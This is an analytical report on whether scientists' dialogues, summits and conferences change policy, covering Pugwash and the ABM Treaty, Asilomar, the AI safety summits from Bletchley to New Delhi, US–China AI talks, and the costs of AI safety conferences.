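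As with leaders' summits, selection makes simple comparisons misleading, because governments tend to tolerate such talks when relations are already improving. One can instead trace the chain of causes in a single case. Each link needs evidence that the change happened, ideally a document from the time, and a reason to think it would not have happened through another channel. Even if each of four links is 80% likely to hold given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only about 41% (0.8⁴).

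### Pugwash and missile defence

The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear weapons. The conferences led to a smaller US–Soviet study group, which the chemist Paul Doty chaired on the American side. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the group's archive, the group received money from the Ford Foundation in 1963 and first met for two weeks in June 1964.

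In 1972, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one. American scientists had been arguing for such limits for years. They said defences would speed up the arms race, because the cheapest response is to build more warheads. Defences would also make a crisis more dangerous, because they work best against the few missiles that survive a first strike, which gives each side a reason to strike first.

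The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the best-known case for the scientists' influence in *Unarmed Forces*. He argues that Soviet scientists took up these arguments at Pugwash and related meetings, then helped persuade their leaders. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* goes through his evidence step by step.

Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the idea to a community of American experts whose theories the US government adopted as its basis for negotiation. So the meetings did not produce the idea. They could only have helped to carry it to Moscow, and American officials could do that too.

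### Did the Soviet scientists change their minds?

The strongest evidence concerns Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation to Pugwash. Rani reports that he was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two American scientists who knew him before and after those meetings credited them with the change.

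*U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' confidential record of the study group's meeting in Moscow in December 1967, shows that the Americans' position had changed too. Millionshchikov recalled that in 1964 the Soviet scientists had not thought it necessary to analyse the proposal to ban missile defences. In 1967 he was pleased that the Americans were now willing to discuss limits on offensive missiles at the same time. The historian Vladimir Khvostov, another Soviet participant, also welcomed this. Jerome Wiesner, a former science adviser to President Kennedy, had set out four options in a memorandum, and Khvostov preferred the one that limited offence and defence together.

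The governments did roughly that in 1972, when they signed an interim agreement on offensive weapons alongside the ABM Treaty. An American wrote the record and had little reason to invent Soviet remarks about American concessions. Each side's scientists probably influenced the other's.

### Did their views reach the leaders?

Soviet officials heard the scientists' discussion firsthand. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies several who observed the meeting, including a first deputy defence minister, a general responsible for arms control and a KGB colonel. They sat at the back and did not take part. The Americans included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant, who became national security adviser just over a year later.

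It is much harder to establish what the scientists told their leaders. At the Moscow meeting, Millionshchikov said it was too early to take the Americans' questions to the government, because a Soviet leader would examine him like a student and he did not yet have the answers. His colleague Aleksandr Vinogradov, a geochemist, complained that governments had not implemented a single Pugwash proposal.

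Five years later, Millionshchikov was more positive. In a September 1972 draft report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, he credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty (quoted in Evangelista, 2023, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*). The report is valuable because it comes from a Soviet archive, but Millionshchikov was assessing his own work a few months after the treaty, when any link to it would have looked impressive.

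In *Arms Control Physics*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (1989) wrote that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, helped persuade their government. Rani found very little direct evidence of scientists appealing to the top leaders. Soviet secrecy could explain the lack of evidence, since private conversations may have left no record. The case that the scientists influenced their government therefore depends mainly on their having had access to its leaders and a motive to persuade them.

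### Would the leaders have agreed anyway?

American officials were making their own case to the Soviet government. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021), by the former Soviet negotiator Yuri Nazarkin, cites a lunch on 16 January 1964, the same month that Millionshchikov was so sceptical. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told the Soviet diplomat Anatoly Dobrynin that both countries could give up building a major missile defence system, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion.

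In June 1967, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilising. A caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". If that is accurate, three years of meetings between scientists had not yet made the argument familiar to him, or at least had not convinced him. But his reaction also suggests that hearing the argument from an American official was not enough. Nazarkin says the American reasoning eventually reached Soviet leaders, but he does not say who was responsible.

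Soviet leaders may not have needed the scientists' argument. If they had concluded that missile defence would not work, they would have lost little by giving it up and could have gained better relations with the United States. Rani considers it about equally likely that their advisers had all become pessimistic about the technology and that significant optimism remained. Evangelista favours the second view, under which the scientists could have had much more influence.

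These judgments allow a rough estimate of the chance that the scientists were necessary. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Soviet leaders needed persuading that defences were dangerous and, if they did, a 50% chance that American officials would eventually have persuaded them without the scientists. The estimate is then 25%. The second figure is only a guess, but the estimate would approach 50% only if the officials were very unlikely to have succeeded alone.

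Bargaining between the governments is another explanation. Nazarkin's chapter quotes the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev, who recalled that the Americans mainly wanted to limit defences, while the Soviet side wanted to limit offensive weapons, in which the United States had a large lead. The two sides took a year and a half, until May 1971, to agree on what to negotiate. On this account, the Soviet Union may have accepted limits on defence partly to obtain limits on offence. Rani, however, thinks the Soviet side proposed extensive limits on defence and was enthusiastic about them, which would be harder to explain by bargaining alone.

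The American government had its own reasons to sign the SALT agreements. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) says that Congress would not have funded the full American system and that a smaller version tended to win support only as a "bargaining chip". *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter about the negotiator Paul Nitze, says that President Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal before the 1972 election campaign and cared little about its details.

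The scientists probably helped Soviet leaders understand the American position, but the treaty would probably have happened without them. Even a one-in-four chance that they were decisive would be a lot for a series of small meetings. But Rani chose Pugwash because it looked like a big success, so the average dialogue has probably achieved much less. She also doubts that the treaty directly slowed the arms race much, and thinks its main benefit was to improve relations and make later agreements easier.

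Her account also fits the evidence from cheaper flights that repeat meetings matter. The scientists first met at the large conferences, but much of the persuading seems to have happened at the smaller meetings in between.

### Asilomar, 1975

Scientists can influence policy more directly when they want to change the rules for their own laboratories. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared accidentally creating new diseases. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. According to Matthew Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025), most were American scientists, but companies and government agencies also sent representatives, and 16 journalists attended.

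In three and a half days, the participants agreed that most of the research could go ahead with precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. The precautions included secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them. The participants also agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments.

This meeting's influence on policy is unusually easy to trace. An advisory committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, first met immediately after the conference. In June 1976, the NIH director issued rules that included many of the Asilomar principles, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Scientists who wanted NIH grants had to follow these rules.

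Some rules would probably have come without the Asilomar conference, because the NIH had set up the committee four months earlier, in October 1974. Lawyers at the conference warned the scientists that if they did not take the lead, people who knew and cared less about the field would step in (Michigan Public, 2025). The meeting's main effects were probably on the rules' content, timing and authorship.

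The conference did not settle the matter for people who lived near the laboratories. On the day the NIH issued its rules, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about banning the research, which would have stopped it at both Harvard and MIT. The conference participants, mostly scientists, could agree on how to contain a bacterium, but they had no authority to decide for the neighbours how much risk was acceptable.

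Critics also object to what the organisers left off the agenda, including biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Commercial interests received little attention, although Stanford was already trying to patent recombinant DNA technology and Paul Berg, one of the organisers, knew this. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technology, was founded the next year.

The narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree so quickly, because most of them wanted to prevent accidents in university laboratories and could do something about them. The narrow agenda also makes Asilomar a doubtful model for technologies whose worst dangers come from deliberate misuse or from companies racing each other.

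The NIH relaxed its rules over the following years as the feared dangers failed to appear. The experiments may have been safe all along, so this does not show that the rules prevented a disaster. But the early restrictions were at least easy to reverse, which was an advantage when nobody could yet estimate the risk.

### AI researchers return to Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, deliberately followed this example. In January 2015, it brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico, and many of them signed an open letter about research to make AI safe and beneficial. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million, which funded a research grant programme. The grants are the most concrete result of the meeting, but Musk had been warning about AI in public since 2014 and might have given the money anyway.

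In 2017, the institute held a second meeting at Asilomar itself. Participants voted on draft principles for AI, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a resolution the following year. The resolution refers to the principles by name, so its link to the meeting is certain, but it imposed no requirements on anyone. A high threshold for agreement also favours principles vague enough for competing companies to accept.

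The Singapore meeting of April 2025 had a more modest aim. Singapore's government hosted more than 100 people from AI companies, universities and public bodies, including researchers from the United States and China. They produced a list of shared research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems already in use.

Rivals can agree on research priorities more easily than on limits, because a company that helps develop better safety tests does not have to give up a product. But contributing to a list does not commit anyone to carry out the research. The best evidence of the list's influence would be funders citing it as a reason for changing their plans, especially if they moved money into areas they had neglected. So far, there is no clear sign that the list has led any funder to do this, or any government or company to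 change its rules.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Participants in Shanghai included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science.

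Each meeting ended with a public statement. In Beijing, the scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, or deceiving its creators. The Venice statement, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces, called on developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross those lines. It suggested that countries could deny market access to developers that failed to meet global standards. The summary in AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also mentions emergency preparedness, independent audits and research on verifying safety claims.

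The statements show that prominent scientists in both countries can agree in public on quite specific demands, but not that anyone changed their mind. Hinton was already warning about the dangers of AI before the first dialogue, and scientists who disagree are unlikely to accept an invitation or sign a statement. The most persuasive evidence for Pugwash, by contrast, was that a prominent sceptic changed their mind.

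Access to leaders is uncertain too. In the 2023 presentation, Evangelista pointed out that respect for scientists gave them privileged access to Soviet leaders, and asked whether the same was true in China. He was discussing nuclear weapons, but the question applies equally to AI. He also noted that Chinese and American experts have far more contact than Soviet and American experts did, so any one channel is less special. For example, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment convenes other Track II dialogues, according to his biography in Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If an idea from one dialogue reaches Beijing or Washington, it could easily have arrived by another route.

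Timing alone can make the dialogues look more influential than they were. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, leading AI companies promised at a government summit in Seoul to define which risks they would consider intolerable, a promise that resembles the scientists' red lines. But the companies already had a model of their own to follow, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies in 2023 that tied safety measures to dangerous capabilities.

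Governments may also want something different from what the scientists offer. In consultations before one of the 2026 international AI meetings, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Pugwash scientists had the advantage of promoting a treaty that leaders already had other reasons to sign.

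As of late 2026, no government or company decision can be clearly traced to these dialogues. That is only weak evidence against them, because the most useful records of the Moscow meeting were confidential when participants wrote them, and the treaty came eight years after the scientists first raised the idea. With little effort, organisers could make the next assessment easier. They could ask participants privately for their views before and after each meeting, note which officials they briefed and when, and seal the answers for ten years. They should also invite some sceptics, so that the meetings include people who need persuading.

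## The AI summits since Bletchley Park

Governments publish what they sign at a summit, so the results of official AI meetings are easier to trace than those of private dialogues between scientists. Governments and AI companies have met at four summits, first at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. None produced binding rules, but alongside the summits governments set up AI safety institutes and commissioned a regular scientific report, and companies made safety promises.

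| Summit | Main text | Who endorsed it | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | None among those attending |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders, by video) | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | China |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
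| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and international organisations, later 91 | None of the main AI powers |

### Texts that officials finished beforehand

The UK government (2023) announced the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the two-day summit. The United States and China both agreed to it. The declaration recognised that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, carries serious risks that governments need to address together. Officials must have settled the wording before the summit, since delegates could hardly have negotiated it in a morning.

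The Paris summit is more clearly documented. France and India co-chaired it, and Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group on governance that met for seven months beforehand. The group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU governments approved the summit statement in a written vote that closed on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. They would have had to approve the statement again if it had changed substantially in Paris.

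Only the signatories remained uncertain. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. In his speech, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation.

Organisers in New Delhi were still collecting endorsements as the summit ended. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which was sent to EU delegations, left the number of countries blank. The declaration, expected on Friday, came out late on Saturday with American and Chinese support, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the number of endorsers at 91, three more than at the close, so some apparently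 joined after delegates had left.

None of these declarations needed people to be in the same room. The deadline of a summit probably helped officials finish them, and a leader appearing on stage may find it harder to refuse to sign. But the United States stayed out of the Paris declaration and joined the New Delhi one under the same president, which suggests that the wording mattered more than the pressure to sign at a summit.

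### National institutes and their network

The British AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind, grew out of a government taskforce set up earlier in 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced it the week before the Bletchley summit, as the MP Julia Lopez notes on her website. The United States announced its own institute during the summit, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Both governments were already building the capacity to test AI models, so the summit probably affected when they made these announcements more than whether they made them.

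The network of institutes is more likely to have needed a summit. The leaders at Seoul agreed to an annex on cooperation between institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members. The United States and Britain had signed their own agreement on testing in April 2024 without a summit. But linking ten members in pairs would take up to 45 such agreements, so it was much easier to get everyone to accept one text.

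The leaders accepted that text by video. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* describes the summit's meetings as generally virtual, although ministers gathered in Seoul on the second day. The summit that relied most on video produced some of the most specific results of the series. This is only one case, and the officials who prepared it had met at Bletchley six months earlier. It fits the EU's experience in 2020, when governments found that video worked best for matters they had already discussed in person.

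### The scientific report

At Bletchley, governments also backed a review of what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. A British government statement to Parliament called it a "State of the Science" report and named the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as its leader. The review became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out days before the Seoul summit. The first full report followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second came out in early February 2026, shortly before the one in New Delhi.

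Scientists can write such a report without a summit, but a review requested by around 30 governments, with experts they nominated, carries more weight with officials than one by volunteers. Governments could also have arranged this through the UN, whose General Assembly voted in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI without a special summit. That vote came 21 months after Bletchley, a long time in a field that changes so quickly, so the summit's main contribution may have been speed. The later summits also gave the writers deadlines and an audience of ministers.

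### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they also promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

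Companies committed to publishing a safety framework, a document explaining how they measure and manage severe risks, before the Paris summit if they had not already done so (UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). More companies joined later, and the UK government last updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to include them on 7 February 2025.

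The timing of the frameworks is the best evidence that an AI summit changed what anyone did. Companies had almost nine months between Seoul and Paris, but Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs between 3 February 2025 and the Paris summit's opening day, 10 February. It is hard to think of another reason for five companies on two continents to finish so close together. The year before, Google had published its framework four days before the Seoul summit.

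xAI's document was a draft, and the company said it would publish a final version within three months. It took six. No summit was due that May, so the missed date drew less attention, though one company's delay could have many causes.

The Paris deadline may only have led companies to publish their safety frameworks sooner. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for a framework from each signatory, and a California law has required one from large frontier developers since January 2026. Most of the big American companies would therefore have had to write one within a year of Paris anyway. Still, the lawmakers could draw on existing frameworks, and the commitments may have made the legal requirement easier to accept. According to Tech Monitor, Bengio said at the time that the voluntary promises would need to be accompanied by regulation.

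### Did the companies keep their word?

In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published. Other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had missed the Paris deadline. Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible.

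The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have closed much of the shortfall without new research. Almost no company had quantified the risk it would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make it pause development. These gaps matter most for judging the Seoul commitments, because a company's promise to stop at an intolerable level of risk means little until it says what that level is.

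The criteria go beyond what the companies agreed to in Seoul, and they apply to what a framework contains, not to how the company behaves. A score of 35% therefore does not mean that a company kept 35% of its promises. Companies' behaviour has also caused disputes. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a safety document until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

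In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2017 Asilomar meeting on AI, graded eight companies on six areas of safety. Its grades allow a rough comparison between companies that signed in Seoul and those that did not.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a safety framework before Seoul | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
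| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| xAI | Yes | No | D |
| Meta | Yes | No | D |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Yes | No | D |
| DeepSeek | No | No | D |
| Alibaba | No | No | D− |

The signatories did better on average, but only because of the three companies that already had a framework. The signatories that started without one received the same grade as DeepSeek, which never signed. This looks like a selection effect, in which companies that already took safety more seriously were willing to promise what they were doing. The closest comparison is between Zhipu, which signed, and DeepSeek, since both are Chinese developers under the same laws, and there was no visible difference between them.

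Eight companies are far too few to rule out an effect, and the grades cover much more than the commitments. Meta and xAI did publish frameworks, unlike the two Chinese companies that had not signed. The Seoul summit probably led several companies to publish frameworks, but there is little sign so far that it made them safer.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, have also talked directly. Their officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so it gave up nothing. China had not previously affirmed it jointly with the United States, and such a statement needs the leaders' authority. But the statement includes no way to verify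 compliance, and nobody outside the two governments can tell whether it changed what either of them did.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. The first meeting, in Beijing, produced confusing reports about AI. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to set shared guardrails, but The Next Web found no schedule, working group or signed text. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology.

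Their second meeting, in Washington in September, produced more. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) attributes the agreement to Xi's state visit, but most of the work came earlier. Economic officials had discussed the channel at trade talks on the Sunday before the visit, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that the first session of the AI dialogue had taken place during those talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for the channel before the leaders met.

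The leaders met in person both times, so that alone cannot explain why September produced an agreement and May did not. By September, officials had had four more months to prepare and faced more public pressure. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes weeks of growing calls for stricter AI regulation before the visit. China also had its own reasons to want a channel. An expert in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* argued that Beijing feared American companies would develop powerful cyber tools and leave Chinese networks exposed to them.

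The leaders' scheduled meetings do seem to have given officials something to aim for. In October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Shortly before that meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

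A statement about weapons came out of Shenzhen. Bessent told an American television channel that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But in the same interview he described the agreement as covering only "major" military operations, which is much narrower. The difference would matter a great deal to a drone operator, and an interview cannot settle it as an agreed text could.

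In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi still disagreed about rules for AI in general. Trump argued that rules might slow innovation, while Xi wanted people to stay in charge of the technology (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next round of the official dialogue was due by the end of November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming. In it, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

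The incident channel may prove the most useful result of these meetings, because its value does not depend on the leaders liking each other. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, similarly saw the emphasis on regular contact between officials as an effort to make stability more durable than the leaders' personal diplomacy. The channel can be fairly judged by whether either side uses it during a real incident and how quickly the other replies.

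### A meeting open to every country

The summit hosts chose whom to invite, and many poorer countries had little part in the early meetings. Every member state could attend the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports several thousand participants from more than 170 countries. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue for discussion, without the power to make binding rules.

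A meeting this large lets many countries speak but leaves little time for each. If 170 governments spoke for five minutes each, the speeches would take more than 14 hours. Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, spoke on behalf of about 40 countries and asked for a process that also gave companies, researchers and civil society a real part. A joint speech like this saves time and gives small states more weight than 40 separate speeches would.

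The dialogue is too recent to have measurably affected national policies. It also lacks the full support of the United States, which has the most powerful AI companies. The Trump administration said in 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. For countries without their own AI industry, though, the alternative was often to have no part in international discussions of AI. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries had taken part in none of seven prominent international AI initiatives.

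### Drift, cost and spectacle

The most serious criticism of the summits is that they have moved away from AI safety, the problem that prompted them. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". The Paris statement lists the digital divide and sustainable development among its priorities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity.

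A dropped task is better evidence of drift than the summit's change of name, which proves little, or its attention to AI access, which is a legitimate subject for governments. In Seoul, governments said they would develop proposals on severe risks with companies and researchers, for discussion before the Paris summit. The proposals were meant to help decide when a model becomes too dangerous to release, but the Paris statement set no thresholds for this. Summit deadlines evidently work better on companies that have each promised a document than on governments that have jointly promised to develop proposals.

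The drift may also come from having more signatories, since a statement that 88 governments and organisations can endorse will usually commit its signatories to less than one that ten can. India's declaration was non-binding and built on broad principles, and Fortune described the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments. Investment announcements have the same problem as the G20's $5 trillion in 2020, because companies can save up plans they have already made and announce them together. ChinaTechNews's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) similarly described Xi's visit to Washington as marked more by pomp than substance.

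Defenders of the summits can argue that they set deadlines, build relationships and include smaller states. The argument about deadlines is fairly strong, since many frameworks came out shortly before the Paris summit. The argument about relationships is harder to check. Officials from the safety institutes do work together, but they could get to know each other at their own network meetings, without 88 delegations. The record on representation is mixed. Kenya joined the network of institutes, and New Delhi gave poorer countries far more prominence than Bletchley had, but signing a general statement gives a government little influence over what a company in California builds.

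The summits cost little compared with what governments spend on AI, so even a modest improvement in policy could justify the expense. Switzerland expects to spend almost six million francs on the next summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). Delegations' travel and the time of ministers and their staff add to that. The attention of the few dozen officials who understand the subject is scarcer than money, and they may spend months negotiating a declaration instead of working on rules or tests at home.

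Geneva's theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", could cover almost any topic. The hosts could still use the summit date as a deadline, as Seoul's hosts did, by asking each company to publish before 21 June the specific capabilities that would make it pause development. They could then open the summit by announcing which companies had done so.

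## AI safety conferences and workshops

AI safety researchers, most of whom will never attend a leaders' summit, meet at conferences and workshops that non-profits and academic societies run, often with money from philanthropists. Some organisers publish budgets and survey results, which contain a lot of information about costs but much less about effects.

### Where the field meets

The largest of these events are the EA Global conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. AI safety is one of its main causes, alongside global health and animal welfare. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the conferences and selects attendees from applicants. The London conference in June 2025 had 1,596 attendees. Harling (2025), in *A reflection on EA Global London*, estimated that they held more than 10,000 meetings over the weekend, or 12 or 13 each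 if every meeting had two people. CEA's schedule for 2026 included London in May and New York in October, according to the Effective Altruism website. Local teams also organise smaller regional conferences called EAGx.

FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, runs more specialised Alignment Workshops on how to make AI systems do what people intend. It holds several alongside big machine-learning conferences so that researchers can attend both on one trip. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that over 300 researchers attended the workshop before NeurIPS, the largest of those conferences. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes 34 talks given to more than 200 people over two days.

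Two of the London talks were about debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute had found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit the judge's biases, while Rory Greig of Google DeepMind had found that debate can make a judge harder to manipulate. A workshop gives such researchers time to work out why their results differ, as the engineers with conflicting semiconductor measurements did.

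Academic meetings are more open. AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, charged researchers $400 to $500 in 2026 and students $250 to $305. AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events* lists a free one-day conference in Oxford in May 2026 that was open to people with no research experience. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before the governments' summit there. NeurIPS and ICML, another big machine-learning conference, also host safety workshops.

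FAR.AI's policy conferences introduce researchers to officials. The first drew more than 150 people to Washington in 2025. *Events* lists one in Brussels for February 2027, six months after the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act. Officials will still be deciding how to apply the law, so researchers could influence those decisions.

### Budgets, and what they leave out

EA Global London cost £1.95 million in 2023, according to *How much do EAGs cost and why* (Nathan, 2023). Venue and catering accounted for 65% of that and travel grants for less than 6%. Few venues can hold 1,500 people, and most of those require organisers to buy food from an in-house caterer at a large mark-up.

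CEA has since cut its costs a lot. The figures for 2024 come from its *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team*.

| Event | Cost per attendee | After ticket income and donations |
|---|---|---|
| EA Global, 2023 average | about $2,000 | about $1,900 |
| EA Global, 2024 average | about $1,600 | about $1,300 |
| EA Global London, 2025 | not published | about $850 |
| EAGx, 2024 average | not published | about $580 |

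Regional conferences are cheaper mainly because they can use smaller venues, such as universities. *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* gives a cost of €387 per attendee, down from €586 at the previous year's Dutch event.

The cuts were also a rough test of what attendees need. In 2024, CEA stopped serving dinner on Saturday and Sunday and removed one stage of talks in Boston. Attendees reported slightly fewer new contacts than in 2023 but were a little more likely to recommend the conferences. Only a couple of people in Boston complained about too few talks. However, attendees would not miss talks they never knew about, and in the computer science study about 30% of the extra citations came from talks people had not sought out.

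The best public figures on the cost of research workshops are grants. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave $166,500 for a two-day alignment workshop before NeurIPS in 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* records $140,000 for a three-day conference at Harvard. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* describes $1.8 million over two years for events, outreach and other programmes. An event may have other income, so its full budget may be larger than the grant.

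Nathan's figures exclude salaries, software and offices, which would add about 25%. They also exclude most attendees' fares and hotels and, above all, their time. If each person at EA Global London in 2025 spent 30 hours on travel, preparation and the conference, the total would be about 48,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work. At $50 an hour, that time would be worth $1,500 per person, nearly twice what CEA spent per person on the conference.

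Weekend events take up free time, which has value even for people who would have spent it resting instead of working on AI safety. A father of two commented on Nathan's post that losing a whole weekend mattered much more to him than a price difference of about $200. The London Alignment Workshop ran on a Monday and Tuesday, so its 200 attendees gave up about 400 working days, or nearly two years of one specialist's work.

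### Connections and career changes

CEA mainly counts connections, which it defines as people an attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour. It reported about 27,000 connections from EA Global in 2024, or nine per attendee, and classed 11,500 of them as impactful. Each connection cost CEA about $140 after ticket income, compared with about $65 at EAGx conferences.

Virtual conferences produce about half as many connections per person as in-person ones, for far less money. Nathan acknowledged that CEA might run only virtual conferences if it cared only about connections per dollar. He thought big career changes were much less likely after an online event, but described this as an intuition.

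Career changes are closer to what CEA wants, but in 2023 it had no measure of how many it achieved per dollar, and it was still developing one in early 2026. In the comments on Li (2026), *CEA is growing again*, a new staff member called measuring effects on careers and donations a top priority. The post reports that the number of different people attending EA Global rose 28%, to 2,943 in 2025. It also estimates that the number of people from CEA's programmes in high-impact roles rose by 20%, but the estimate has no comparison group, and people may attend because they already have such a role.

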